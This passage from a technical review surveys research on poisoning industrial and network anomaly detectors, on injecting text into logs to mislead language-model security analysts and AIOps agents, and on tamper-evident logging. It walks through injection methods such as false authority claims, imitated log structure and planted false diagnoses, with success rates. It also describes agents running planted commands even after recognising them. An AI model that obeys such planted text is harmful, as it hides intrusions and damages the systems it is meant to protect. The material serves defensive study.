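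Both the comparison and the pruning depend on data that the attacker hasn't touched. The utility could set aside a sample of traffic whose origin it has checked, but 130 bad flows among 13 million would be easy to miss if it collected the sample the same way as the rest.

### Opposite results from the same water plant

Industrial detectors learn from sensor readings that are related by physical laws, which might make the detectors harder to poison. Two studies that share some authors reached opposite conclusions about whether it does. Both used recordings from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant in Singapore, which cover seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks.

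The detector in both studies is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a set of readings and then tries to reconstruct them. It learns to reconstruct normal readings well, so a large residual, the difference between the readings and their reconstruction, suggests an attack. It retrains regularly on new readings that raised no alarm. The attacker controls one sensor and knows everything about the detector, including when it retrains. As with the centroid detector, the attacker makes each false reading slightly more abnormal than the last, until the detector accepts the reading needed for the real attack.

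Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, tried this with ten of the recorded attacks and concluded that the detector was resilient to all of them. Many of the attacks used readings far outside the normal range, such as a level sensor reading of 1.8 on a scale where the highest normal reading was 1. When the changes were made smaller, four attacks succeeded. Adding two related signals to the model stopped three of these, and halving the alarm threshold stopped the fourth. The researchers suggested that the physical links between readings made the detector hard to manipulate.

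Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, tested seven attacks, all of them among the earlier ten. Their simpler method, which moves step by step from normal readings towards the attack, succeeded on six of the seven, however long the sequences of readings that the detector examined. The seventh, a gradual false fall in a tank's level, also succeeded easily at the usual alarm threshold. With the threshold halved, it worked only on the version that examined the shortest sequences. The 2021 paper doesn't discuss the earlier result, but one attack appears in both studies under nearly the same conditions:

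| | 2020 study | 2021 study |
|---|---|---|
| Signals in the model | Tank level, inflow, valve, pump | The same four |
| Alarm threshold, as a share of the normal range | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Readings examined at a time | 2 | 2 |
| Source of the attack data | Recorded during the attack | Normal recordings with the level altered |
| Size of the false change | Reduced to 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Result | Failed | Succeeded with one or two poisoned sequences |

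The source of the attack data probably explains the difference in this case, since the number of signals and the threshold can't. The SWaT recordings contain the false readings but not the true ones they replaced. Kravchik and colleagues tried to reconstruct the true readings but decided that errors in the reconstruction would distort the experiment, so they applied the same kinds of false change to normal recordings instead. This also kept every change within the width of the sensor's normal range. In the 2020 study, the attacker had to make the detector accept everything in the attack recording, which could include changes in the plant unrelated to the false level.

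The 2021 version may be too easy for the attacker, because in a real plant the controller would react to the false level by moving valves and switching pumps, and those changes would also reach the detector. Neither study tested its attacks on the running plant. The poison also took too long to calculate in real time.

Even so, the later study makes it unsafe to rely on physics alone for protection. It tested three defences:

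- **A lower alarm threshold.** Attackers needed more poison, and some attacks failed. On the SWaT data, the threshold could drop from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms.
- **Longer sequences of readings.** These usually made poisoning harder and cost little accuracy. The detector's overall score fell from about 0.85 to 0.83.
- **Two detectors with different sequence lengths.** In a test on artificial signals, the attacker needed 8 poisoned sequences to deceive one detector and 5 to deceive the other, but 62 to deceive both at once. That was more than six times the original training data.

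The third defence looks promising, but the researchers tried it only with their simpler attack.

### Separate false readings for the controller and the detector

An attacker who can change the detector's live inputs may not need to poison it. Kravchik and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Erba and others on water distribution systems. The attacker, who knew the detector, sent one set of false readings to the controller to cause the damage and another to the autoencoder-based detector to hide it. The attack worked in real time. In another study that year, Zizzo and others concealed most of the attacks in the SWaT recordings by altering the readings sent to a detector.

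At the utility, such an attacker could keep the pump running by telling the controller that the tank was at 2 m, while sending the detector a believable series of normal levels. If both systems received the same readings, the attacker would have to find one false value that misled the controller without setting off the detector. According to Kravchik and colleagues, earlier work found that this could be very hard for an attacker with control of only some of the sensors, which is why such an attacker might turn to poisoning.

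They consider a shared false reading the more realistic case, because sensors are often spread over a wide area while the network behind the controller is physically protected. Sending different readings to the controller and the detector usually requires access to that network. The utility can make this attack harder by regularly comparing the readings the controller used with those the detector received. The comparison has to run on a machine the attacker doesn't control, and it won't reveal a gauge that sends the same false level to both.

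### Old datasets and generous assumptions

How strong a defence appears can depend on the dataset. Nkashama and colleagues trained six anomaly detectors on normal traffic mixed with different amounts of ordinary attack traffic. The attack traffic wasn't designed to deceive the detectors, so the test is milder than most poisoning experiments. The table gives the F1 scores of four of the detectors. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and a perfect score is 100.

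| Detector | NSL-KDD, clean training data | NSL-KDD, 12% attacks added | CSE-CIC-IDS2018, clean training data | CSE-CIC-IDS2018, 12% attacks added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUAD | 92 | 92 | 68 | 44 |
| Plain autoencoder | 94 | 81 | 63 | 42 |
| NeuTraLAD | 94 | 82 | 62 | 25 |
| DSEBM | 93 | 79 | 33 | 32 |

DUAD repeatedly removes suspicious records from its own training data. This seems to solve the problem completely on NSL-KDD, but DUAD loses about a third of its score on the newer dataset. A small drop is not always a good sign, because a detector may score poorly to begin with, as DSEBM (last row) does on the newer data.

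NSL-KDD is a cleaned-up version of KDDCUP, which was more than 20 years old in 2022. KDDCUP contains many duplicate records, and 80% of its traffic is attacks. Nkashama and colleagues swapped its labels to make attacks the minority, so the detectors learned "normal" behaviour from records of attacks. Li and colleagues also used these two datasets, and a third that began in 2006, so their results are weak evidence about present-day networks.

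Labelling errors matter more when the poisoned share is tiny. If 0.01% of the labels in Spelter's training data were wrong, about 1,300 flows would be mislabelled, ten times as many as were poisoned in the headline result. These errors could make the detector miss some attacks even if nobody had poisoned the data. They would also make sanitisation harder, because the poisoned records would be a small minority of the records that looked wrong.

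Many of the experiments also assume that the attacker knows a lot. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the details of the training data, and both SWaT studies assume complete knowledge of the detector. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, made a similar assumption about training data. They called it "generally, an unrealistic assumption", but argued that a real attacker could collect substitute data from the same kind of source. That is plausible for email or common Windows programs, which anyone can collect, but less so for the utility's tank, because an outsider has no similar plant to record and would first have to steal the utility's readings.

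## Experiments on language models that read logs

An outsider can mislead a language-model analyst by sending text to the monitored system, because the analyst reads logs that record what visitors send. The attacker doesn't need to steal readings or get into the training data. Telemetry injection of this kind is a form of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker puts text meant to steer a model into data that the model will later read. A model may never retrieve a web page where an attacker has planted such text, but security logs are designed to record attackers' messages.

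Triggering an error is an especially easy way to get text into a log. When a program can't process a request, the error message usually includes the input that caused the failure, to help engineers diagnose it. Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, points out that any ordinary user whose input triggers an error can therefore put text in a company's cloud logs without permissions in its cloud account. Some fields may not reach the SIEM. Seymour, in *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster for the DEF CON 34 security conference, lists the attacker-controlled fields that do in a real company's pipeline.

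Databases have a similar problem called SQL injection, where a visitor types part of a database command into a form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. But a language model receives its instructions and data as one stream of text. For this reason, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fixed as thoroughly, according to Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026).

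### Commands, false authority and imitated logs

Pandey and Bhujang tested four ways of misleading an analyst:

- **A direct command** tells the model to ignore its instructions and call the entry harmless.
- **A false claim of authority** pretends that the security team has already approved the entry, like the approval typed as a username at the utility.
- **Imitated structure** makes the log appear to end early and adds a verdict that seems to come from the logging system.
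- **Disguised encoding** makes a command look like encoded machine data.

They tried each method on three tasks and against four levels of defence, for a total of 48 combinations. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, analysed the logs. For each combination they generated 200 artificial log entries, 120 of which recorded attacks such as SQL injection. They added misleading text to one field that an attacker could control in each of those 120 entries.

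The simplest defence put labels around each field and told the model that the contents were untrusted data. A stronger version also scrubbed the fields by replacing phrases that looked like injected instructions. Another combined the labels with restricted output, so the model could only choose from a fixed list of verdicts or ready-made sentences. The table shows how often the misleading text worked, except for disguised encoding, which never worked.

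| Task | Misleading text | No defence | Labels | Labels and scrubbing | Labels and restricted output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify the entry | Direct command | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| | Imitated structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summarise it | Direct command | 7% | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| | Imitated structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
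| Recommend a response | Direct command | 9% | 4% | 8% | 1% |
| | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| | Imitated structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Averaged over all methods and tasks, the attack success rate fell from 26.6% with no defence to 11.8% with restricted output. These averages make the defences look better than they are, because they include methods that an attacker would soon abandon. If the attacker used the best method for each task, the average would be 68% with no defence, 43% with labels, 26% with scrubbing and 30% with restricted output. The difference between scrubbing and restricted output is within the margin of error.

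Two results were worse when the output was restricted than with labels alone. The success rate of false authority rose from 15% to 33% when the model classified logs and from 11% to 20% when it recommended a response. For classification, Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the model still reads the false claim before it answers, and that a forced choice leads it to label more doubtful cases "benign".

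### Why summaries did worst

Planted text can influence more decisions when a model summarises a log entry than when it only classifies the entry as an attack or not. A summary also requires choosing which evidence to include and how much certainty to express, and planted text can influence all of these decisions. In one example, an entry contained an obvious SQL injection attempt, followed by a fake end to the log and a false verdict that the entry was harmless, and the model's output described the traffic as routine.

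With no defence, imitated structure corrupted 96% of the summaries. Almost all of these left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, rather than labelling it "benign". If the utility checked its summaries by searching for the word "benign", it would miss nearly all of these failures.

Part of the gap between the tasks comes from the scoring. A classification counted as corrupted only if the model answered "benign", whereas a summary could fail in several ways. The model also processed one entry at a time, so no other entries could reduce the planted text's influence.

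Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* shows how much this can matter. The project tested five small open models that summarised batches of network logs. A planted instruction, hidden in the field that identifies a visitor's browser, told the model to refer the incident to an attacker's email address. As in many real systems, a retrieval program chose which entries the model would see, based on their relevance to the analyst's question. The average success rates were:

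| Planted text | 10 entries | 50 entries | 100 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plain instruction | 60% | 0% | 0%, never retrieved |
| One instruction disguised as a security event | 56% | 0%, never retrieved | 0% |
| Several copies of the instruction | 14% | 14% | 1% |

In the two "never retrieved" tests, the model couldn't have followed the planted instruction because it never received it. Researchers who don't record what the model received could mistake this for resistance. In the other tests with one planted entry among 50 or 100, the model received the entry every time and didn't follow its instruction, so the surrounding entries seem to have weakened its effect.

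A large log is still a poor defence, because a query may return only a small part of it. The utility's SIEM may store millions of entries, but an analyst who asks about failed logins in the past hour might get only six entries. Small organisations and quiet nights also produce small batches.

Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) report much higher success rates in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*. They used a collection of 12,847 log entries, a fifth of which contained text planted to hide an attack, fake one, extract information or take over the model's answer. Across three production models, the planted text succeeded 83.4% of the time on average.

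Karanjai and colleagues also split the planted text across several log entries. A filter that checks one entry at a time can miss the attack because each fragment looks harmless, but the model reads the entries together and can combine them. The split attacks succeeded 76.4% of the time. Combining input filtering, a stronger prompt and output checks reduced successful attacks by 90.4%, leaving a success rate of 8.4%. That rate is for a single attempt, and an attacker can easily send more log entries. If attempts were independent, ten of them would give a 58% chance of at least one success.

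### Agents that run planted commands

An agent that can run commands may do damage itself, whereas a person misled by a wrong summary may still notice the mistake. Shah tested eight models as agents that investigated faults in a cloud system. The agents could read logs and run commands, but the test software intercepted every command before it took effect.

The test used 32 logs and reports containing planted commands, many of them presented as the official repair for a fault. Shah gave each model every document five times, making 160 trials per model. Shah then repeated the test with an added instruction to report findings but not carry out repairs.

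| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran any dangerous command | Ran the planted command when told not to make repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% |
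| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

The first column of results counts only exact copies of the planted command. The second includes dangerous commands that the model wrote itself, perhaps influenced by planted text. To judge that influence, Shah also gave the models ten harmless logs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran no dangerous commands on these, so the planted text probably accounts for much of its 19.4% rate in the attack trials. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands in 18% of the harmless trials and 15.6% of the attack trials, so its result may have little to do with the attack. An agent that runs dangerous commands on harmless logs is risky even when nobody is attacking it. The software identified dangerous commands by matching text patterns that Shah hadn't validated, so these figures are approximate.

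Models sometimes caused harm even after recognising an attack. Sonnet identified the planted text in 72% of trials, including some in which it then ran dangerous commands. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a suspicious web address in one planted command, removed the address and ran the rest of the command, which changed a setting on a production system. Devstral's stated reason for its actions was that the logs documented the solution.

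Prompt-injection filters also missed almost all of the 32 attacks. Microsoft's and an open-source filter each caught one, and Google's caught none. All three detected the same text when Shah removed the log formatting around it. Shah argues that these filters learn to recognise blunt commands, and that timestamps, service names and error codes make a planted command look like ordinary technical writing.

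### A false diagnosis and a harmful repair

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, attacked AIOps agents, which diagnose faults in computer systems and propose or carry out repairs. Suppose the utility uses one to keep its customer website running. The attack would go as follows:

1. The attacker studies the public parts of the website to learn what software it uses, then chooses a harmful "repair", such as returning to an old version with a known security flaw.
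2. The attacker writes a short false diagnosis, which gives a believable cause for some errors and recommends the harmful repair as the cure.
3. The attacker sends requests that are bound to fail, with the diagnosis in fields that the website might log. Some of the error messages include it.
4. The errors set off an alarm, which activates the agent. In the experiments, the alarm required more than 100 errors in a minute.
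5. The agent looks for the cause, finds the planted diagnosis in the logs and adopts it.
6. Once somebody has made the repair, the attacker exploits the weakness.

The planted text contains an easy answer to the problem the agent is trying to solve, not an instruction to abandon its task. The attacker also causes real errors that seem to support this answer.

Pasquini and colleagues tested the attack on three simulated applications (a social network, a shop and a hotel booking site), with two agent designs, two models and three harmful repairs. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times. The agents adopted the attacker's repair in about 90% of the 180 trials. Agents using GPT-4o did so in 96% of their trials, and those using the newer GPT-4.1 in 84%.

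The attacker didn't need to know which fields the application recorded. On the shop site, only about one request in 18 left planted text in the telemetry, but the attack succeeded 92% of the time. The success rate was lowest on the hotel site, at 82%, because that site recorded only the web addresses of requests, and their encoding garbled the diagnosis.

An attack counted as successful if the agent proposed the attacker's repair. A person who had to approve the repair could still refuse it, but might not see anything wrong. In one run, the agent added the web server's exact version number to its report, which made the false diagnosis look better researched than it was. The researchers used another language model to judge whether the repair matched the attacker's aim. They checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no errors.

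The attack also worked when the attacker waited for a scheduled inspection instead of setting off an alarm. It succeeded this way in 11 of 15 trials against the most resistant combination of agent and model.

Microsoft's and Meta's injection detectors missed every false diagnosis, and the research detector DataSentinel missed 85%. Ten standard prompt-injection texts, by contrast, never persuaded the agent, which recognised the attempt as malicious in more than half of the trials. Pandey and Bhujang's direct commands had also failed at classification. Shah found that GPT-4o resisted an obvious command in all five trials but ran a disguised one in all five. A utility that tested its AI analyst only with crude commands could easily and wrongly conclude that it was safe.

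### Removing text that outsiders wrote

Pasquini and colleagues' defence, AIOpsShield, removes all the text that outsiders can write, whether malicious or not, before the agent reads the telemetry. This is feasible because most telemetry has a regular structure. A failed login, for example, always produces a line of the same form, in which only the time, the username and a few other fields vary.

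Before the agent goes into service, AIOpsShield sends the application many requests containing a unique marker, then searches the telemetry for it. Outsiders can write to any field where the marker appears. A language model drafts a template for each type of entry, and the researchers recommend that people check these drafts.

When the system is running, AIOpsShield compares each log entry with the templates and replaces the untrusted values with neutral names. At the utility, a false approval typed as a username might become "User 12". The same value always gets the same name, so the agent can still see that one username had 50 failed logins. Engineers can look up the original text if they need it.

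AIOpsShield needed 84, 12 and 132 templates for the three applications. When the researchers repeated their attacks with it in place, none succeeded. They also gave an agent 12 ordinary faults, three times each, to test whether removing the text hurt its performance. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 attempts without AIOpsShield and in 17 with it.

The test was small, and the agent never solved five of the 12 tasks under either condition. An engineer can diagnose the faults, such as a wrong port number or a missing database user, without knowing what visitors typed.

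A security analyst often needs to see the text an attacker sent, because it may be the only evidence of an SQL injection attempt. If AIOpsShield replaced that text with "Request 31", it would remove the evidence along with any planted instruction. The utility could first run a rule-based detector on the original text and pass only the result to the model, for example that request 31 matched a rule for SQL injection. The model could then analyse only attacks that the rules recognise, which removes some of the benefit of using a language model.

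AIOpsShield also can't protect:

- **Fields that the setup missed.** The defender knows the application better than an outsider does, but a software update could add a new error message that no template covers.
- **Telemetry without a regular structure**, because a template can't separate the trusted text from the untrusted.
- **Other sources of text.** An attacker who gets a malicious tool into the agent's toolbox can mislead it through the tool's output.
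- **Telemetry from a compromised machine.** An intruder who controls the machine can put false text in fields that the templates treat as trusted.

The attacker can still control how many errors occur and when. A flood of failed requests might lead the agent to restart a healthy service, even if the agent never reads any text the attacker wrote. Pasquini and colleagues repeated only their original attacks, not new ones designed to get around AIOpsShield, so the success rate of zero applies only to the attacks they tested.

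### Labels, cross-checks and limits on action

Field labels keep the text that AIOpsShield removes, so an analyst can still read an attacker's request. However, the defence depends on the model treating labelled text as data, which Pandey and Bhujang found to be unreliable. Labels reduced the success rate of false-authority attacks on classification from 68% to 15%, but attacks that imitated structure still corrupted 75% of summaries. Scrubbing helps against known phrases, but a believable diagnosis written by an attacker may not contain any.

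If a model can only return "benign", "suspicious" or "malicious", an attacker can't use it to pass on a false email address or a harmful command. The attacker can still make it return the wrong label, and can hide an intrusion by getting it labelled "benign".

Another approach compares the planted claim with evidence that the attacker can't write. *HunterAgent* (2026) reconstructs an intruder's movements from several kinds of telemetry. In one test, an attacker who knew how it worked added forged network records amounting to 5% of a computer's daily total. The share of the reconstruction's findings that were correct (its precision) fell by 8.7 percentage points to 81.7%. Comparison with other kinds of records reduced the attack's effect.

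The records have to be independent of the attacker as well as of one another. In the attack on the utility's website, the attacker's requests affected the error count, the alarm and the logs, so all three would indicate a problem. The agent would need to check the claimed cause, for instance by reading the web server's settings to see whether it lacked the feature named in the diagnosis.

Separating reading from acting assumes that the model's conclusion will sometimes be wrong, whereas the defences so far try to keep it correct. Like *Constrained-Action AI Remediation*, *PocketAgents* (2026) limits the model to an approved list of actions. Its design also calls for checking that the machine or account named in the model's report appears in the telemetry. An attacker who misled the model could still get an approved action applied to the wrong target, such as a healthy laptop.

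Shah proposes sorting an agent's commands by risk. Reading would need no approval, changes would need a person's consent, and commands that alter permissions or run arbitrary programs would be blocked. Shah didn't test this, but an agent that has no tools for changing anything can't run a planted command. Telling the agent in its prompt not to make changes gives weaker protection, because it still has the tools. Llama 3.3 ran 30% of the planted commands even when told not to make repairs.

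Emerging Evaluations Project describes a pattern, recommended by the security organisation OWASP, in which one model reads the untrusted text and a more privileged model controls the tools. The first model should pass on only a restricted answer, because a free-text summary could carry the planted text to the second model.

These measures work best in combination, because they fail in different ways. For its website, the utility could remove visitors' text before the agent reads the logs and require a person to approve repairs. For its security analyst, which needs some of that text, the utility could label the fields, let rule-based detectors raise alarms that the model can't cancel, and limit which machines the analyst may isolate. No experiment has measured such a combination against an attacker who knows about every measure in it.

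### Results on newer models

Most of the detailed results come from models that their makers have since replaced. Pandey and Bhujang used GPT-4o mini, and Pasquini and colleagues used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1. Shah's April 2026 tests included newer models, but Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Old results can be badly misleading. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst based on earlier research, and it predicted that direct commands would hide 92% of attacks from an undefended classifier, but they hid none from the real model.

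On a general benchmark of indirect prompt injection, which isn't specific to logs, newer models vary widely. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives these chances of a successful attack:

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

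Even the smallest success rate in the table would matter for an AI analyst that reads attackers' text all day. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna, a less robust model from the same family as Sol, succeeded within 15 attempts 43.9% of the time.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested two newer models, Gemini 4 and a smaller "flash-lite" model, on security alerts, comparing each case with and without planted text. When the text appeared in half of the fields that an attacker could write to, flash-lite saw it in 13 cases and Gemini 4 in seven, and neither closed a case because of it. When the text appeared in every such field of the attack's own records, flash-lite closed one case because of it but kept open three that it would otherwise have closed. Gemini 4 closed none and treated the text as further evidence of an attack.

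There were no failures in the seven cases, which is encouraging, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about a third. The planted text consisted of fixed, instruction-like phrases, a weak test by the study's own account, and didn't include believable false diagnoses like those that deceived the AIOps agents. The changes were also hard to separate from chance, since about 10% of verdicts changed for other reasons.

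Another recent experiment suggests that planted text can still strongly affect capable models. Help Net Security reports that the security company Tracebit put text in decoy passwords and keys to stop AI agents attacking a simulated company. The text was designed to trigger the models' own safety rules. Agents based on five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed at least one attack in 91% of runs without the text and 15% with it.

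Tracebit used this method for defence, but an attacker might plant similar text in a log. If the text made the utility's analyst refuse to process a batch, it could hide the intrusion without making the model reach a false conclusion. Seymour lists this kind of denial of analysis among the possible effects of telemetry injection. The utility should therefore treat a refusal as an alarm and send the batch to a person.

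Older and smaller models will also remain in use, because they are cheaper and an organisation can run them on its own computers without sending its logs elsewhere. The five models in *The blind sentinel* are of this kind. Two of them followed a disguised instruction in at least 98% of runs with ten log entries.

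## Measured performance of tamper-evident logging systems

The defences against planted text assume that the log still contains what the machine recorded. On a busy server, whether this is true depends on how quickly the logging software protects each entry and whether it can keep up with the rate of new entries.

### Racing the logging software

Detailed security logs on Linux record system calls, which are requests that programs make to the kernel (the core of the operating system), such as to open a file or start another program. The kernel creates an entry for each call and puts it in a queue in memory. A separate logging program later removes the entry from the queue, tags it and stores it. Designers of earlier secure logs treated this whole process as instantaneous. In *Logging to the Danger Zone*, Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues (2020) found that it takes 25 to 250 milliseconds.

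An intruder who gains root access (full control of the machine) while entries about the break-in are still queued for tagging can change or delete them. The logging program then tags whatever is left with genuine keys. Changing the key after every entry doesn't prevent this, because the program hasn't yet tagged the entries that the intruder alters.

Paccagnella and colleagues demonstrated the attack with two real vulnerabilities, one to get into the machine and one to gain root access. The break-in produced 176 log entries, which they then tried to intercept with their own tool. Hoang, Wu and Yuan explain in *Faster Yet Safer* that the delay grows with system load, so an attacker can gain time by setting off a burst of events.

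Even a much shorter delay can give an attacker enough time to tamper with log entries. In *Sealing the Window*, Mishra and Sekar tried the available exploits for three recent Linux vulnerabilities, and all of them finished within 15 milliseconds. eAudit, a fast logger without tags, left entries exposed for close to 100 milliseconds. The delay could reach several seconds when few entries were arriving, because eAudit was then slow to empty its buffers.

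### Tagging entries as the kernel creates them

Paccagnella and colleagues addressed this with KennyLoggings, which computes each entry's tag inside the kernel before the entry joins the queue. By the time an intruder has root access, the kernel has already tagged the entries about the break-in and erased the keys it used. The intruder can still alter those entries, but the tags will no longer match.

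The extra step takes 340 nanoseconds, and *Logging to the Danger Zone* reports an overall overhead of 8% to 11% for programs that generate a lot of log entries. The overhead is higher when many threads (parallel strands of a program) make system calls at once, because they have to take turns using the current key. In one test with up to eight threads, reading a single byte took between 20% and 48% longer.

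KennyLoggings also computes 200,000 keys in advance to save time, which leaves 3.2 MB of secrets in memory for an attacker to look for. Hoang and colleagues' alternative, QuickLog2, needs only 48 bytes. It takes 205 nanoseconds to sign a 256-byte entry, compared with 362 for KennyLoggings, and it keeps one tag for the whole log:

T ← T ⊕ MAC(Kᵢ, entry i)

The symbol ⊕ means exclusive-or, which compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. The order of the terms doesn't affect the result, so if two entries shared a key, an intruder could swap them without changing T. QuickLog2 prevents this by using each key only once.

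### Tags, hardware and immediate copying

Tags show that an intruder has deleted log entries, but they don't restore them. Mishra and Sekar point out that without the missing entries, investigators can't tell which vulnerability the intruder used or which files the intruder touched, so they have to treat the whole machine as compromised.

Copying each log entry to another machine immediately would preserve it. But *HardLog* explains that this makes the monitored machine far too slow, so existing systems send entries in batches, sometimes after tens of seconds. HardLog instead connects the machine to a dedicated device that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. For the most critical events, the machine waits until the device has the entry. Other entries reach the device within 15 milliseconds.

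OmniLog uses processor features to keep the log in memory that the operating system can't alter. *The HitchHiker’s Guide to High-Assurance System Observability Protection with Efficient Permission Switches* (2024) describes a later design that protects the log by repeatedly switching memory permissions. This design cut the delay before protection by 93% to 99% compared with earlier hardware designs, with an average overhead below 6%. Zhao and colleagues object that the switching still adds significant overhead on machines that log heavily.

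Mishra and Sekar returned to copying over the network with WinSeal, which requires no special hardware. It sends entries to a locked-down server almost immediately, without making the monitored program wait for each one to arrive. The delay was usually between 0.7 and 5 milliseconds and always below 10, which is shorter than HardLog's limit for ordinary events.

| Method | What an intruder with root access can do to earlier entries | Requirements | Reported overhead |
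|---|---|---|---|
| Tags in the kernel (KennyLoggings, QuickLog2) | Delete or alter them, but not secretly | A modified kernel | 8–11% for KennyLoggings |
| Protected hardware (HardLog) | Alter non-critical entries from the last 15 ms | A separate device and a modified kernel | 6.3% on average |
| Immediate copying (WinSeal) | Alter entries from the last few milliseconds | A secure server and a fast, reliable network | 9.5%, or 15% with tags as well |

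The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the tests used different programs and baselines. KennyLoggings' figure seems to be the overhead of adding tags to ordinary logging, whereas WinSeal's includes the overhead of logging itself. But the different baselines can't fully explain the differences in the results. When Mishra and Sekar tested KennyLoggings and QuickLog2 themselves, the overheads were several times that of Auditd, the standard Linux logger on which both systems are based.

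Suppose an intruder needs 12 milliseconds to gain root access on the utility's remote-access server. If WinSeal's delay is 5 milliseconds, the log entries from the first 7 milliseconds have reached the other server by then, and these probably show how the intruder got in. If a half-second network failure covers the attack, no entries from it get there in time. WinSeal can therefore add tags too, which would at least reveal that entries had been deleted. For a laptop that is often offline, Mishra and Sekar recommend relying mainly on tags.

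### How Nitro works

Zhao and colleagues' own system, Nitro, also tags entries in the kernel but is faster. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets engineers run small, automatically checked programs inside the kernel without modifying it. Hoang helped design both QuickLog2 and Nitro.

The main change is that each processor core signs its own entries. A core has a key K, a secret state S and a running tag T, and doesn't wait for the others. For each new entry, it does the following:

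1. It updates the tag, T ← T ⊕ MAC(K, entry).
2. It uses S to compute a new key, a new state and a random-looking value X called a mask.
3. It overwrites the old key and state.
4. Occasionally, it also saves an encrypted copy of the tag, T ⊕ X, with the log.

An auditor who has the starting secrets can repeat these calculations. Suppose a core saves an encrypted tag after every 1,000 entries, and an intruder changes entry 4,500. The auditor's results match the saved tags up to entry 4,000 but not at entry 5,000, so the auditor can still rely on the first 4,000 entries.

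The test machine's 36 cores together held about 1.2 KB of secret keys and states. The auditor has to use timestamps to merge 36 streams of entries, one from each core. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the merged logs showed the same relationships between events as a single central log.

Nitro also moves entries out of memory less often, because an intruder can't alter a signed entry without detection, whether it is in memory or on disk. Each core empties its buffer into a larger shared one every 200 milliseconds, and Nitro writes the shared buffer to disk once a second. Its entries averaged 24 bytes in a mail-server test, compared with 850 for Auditd.

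Unlike Nitro, WinSeal moves entries out as fast as possible, because it is designed to preserve them. Nitro's slower schedule gives an intruder more time to destroy entries, but not to hide the destruction. Zhao and colleagues assume that the machine periodically sends its log to a trusted machine, and suggest combining signatures with hardware like HardLog's.

### Speed and lost entries

Zhao and colleagues ran seven stress tests and several ordinary tasks, such as web browsing and file compression, repeating each experiment 30 times. They report that Nitro performed 10 to 25 times better than existing protected loggers under stress and 2 to 10 times better on ordinary tasks. Nitro's overhead was similar to or lower than that of eAudit, which has no tags.

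They also measured how many entries each system lost under the heaviest load. To find out whether tags could simply be added to a fast logger, they built a version of eAudit that used Nitro's cryptography. The table gives results from five of the seven tests:

| Stress test | QuickLog2 | eAudit with tags | eAudit | Nitro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail server | 94% | 36% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Web server | 95% | 35% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
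| Archiving files | 96% | 40% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| Repeated reads and writes | 98% | 52% | 4.9% | 2.2% |
| Compiling the Linux kernel | 31% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

QuickLog2 lost 31% to 98% of its entries because Auditd discards entries when it can't keep up. The paper's summary gives that range for other systems in general, but it applies only to QuickLog2. The poor results for eAudit with tags suggest that cryptography alone doesn't account for Nitro's performance. In the mail-server test with 16 threads, separate signing on each core explained 80% of the differences in running time between designs, and buffering explained most of the rest.

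Nitro also detected every alteration in two simulated attacks, each repeated 20 times, and correctly identified the entries that hadn't changed. For this test it saved an encrypted tag after every entry. If it saved tags only occasionally, it would still detect an alteration but locate it less precisely.

Losses on this scale could cause an analysing system to miss an attack even if nobody has tampered with the log. Suppose the utility's detector raises an alarm after ten failed logins in a minute, but the server loses 94% of its entries. On average, an attacker could make about 167 attempts before ten of them reached the detector. If a break-in produced 20 entries and each had an independent 94% chance of being lost, there would be a 29% chance that none survived. Real losses come in bursts, so a short break-in while the server is busy could disappear completely. An attacker might make the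 server busy by flooding it with requests, which doesn't require root access.

Detectors that learn the usual sequence of entries may flag a gap in normal activity as an attack. If the training data contains such gaps, the detector may learn to treat them as normal.

Lost entries can also look like tampering. According to Mishra and Sekar, losing one entry in earlier systems makes it impossible to verify the ones after it. WinSeal numbers its entries and uses each entry's number to choose its key, so a gap doesn't affect later entries. Nitro seems to have the same weakness as the earlier systems when an entry is lost after a core has signed it. Its losses are small, but they were rarely zero under stress.

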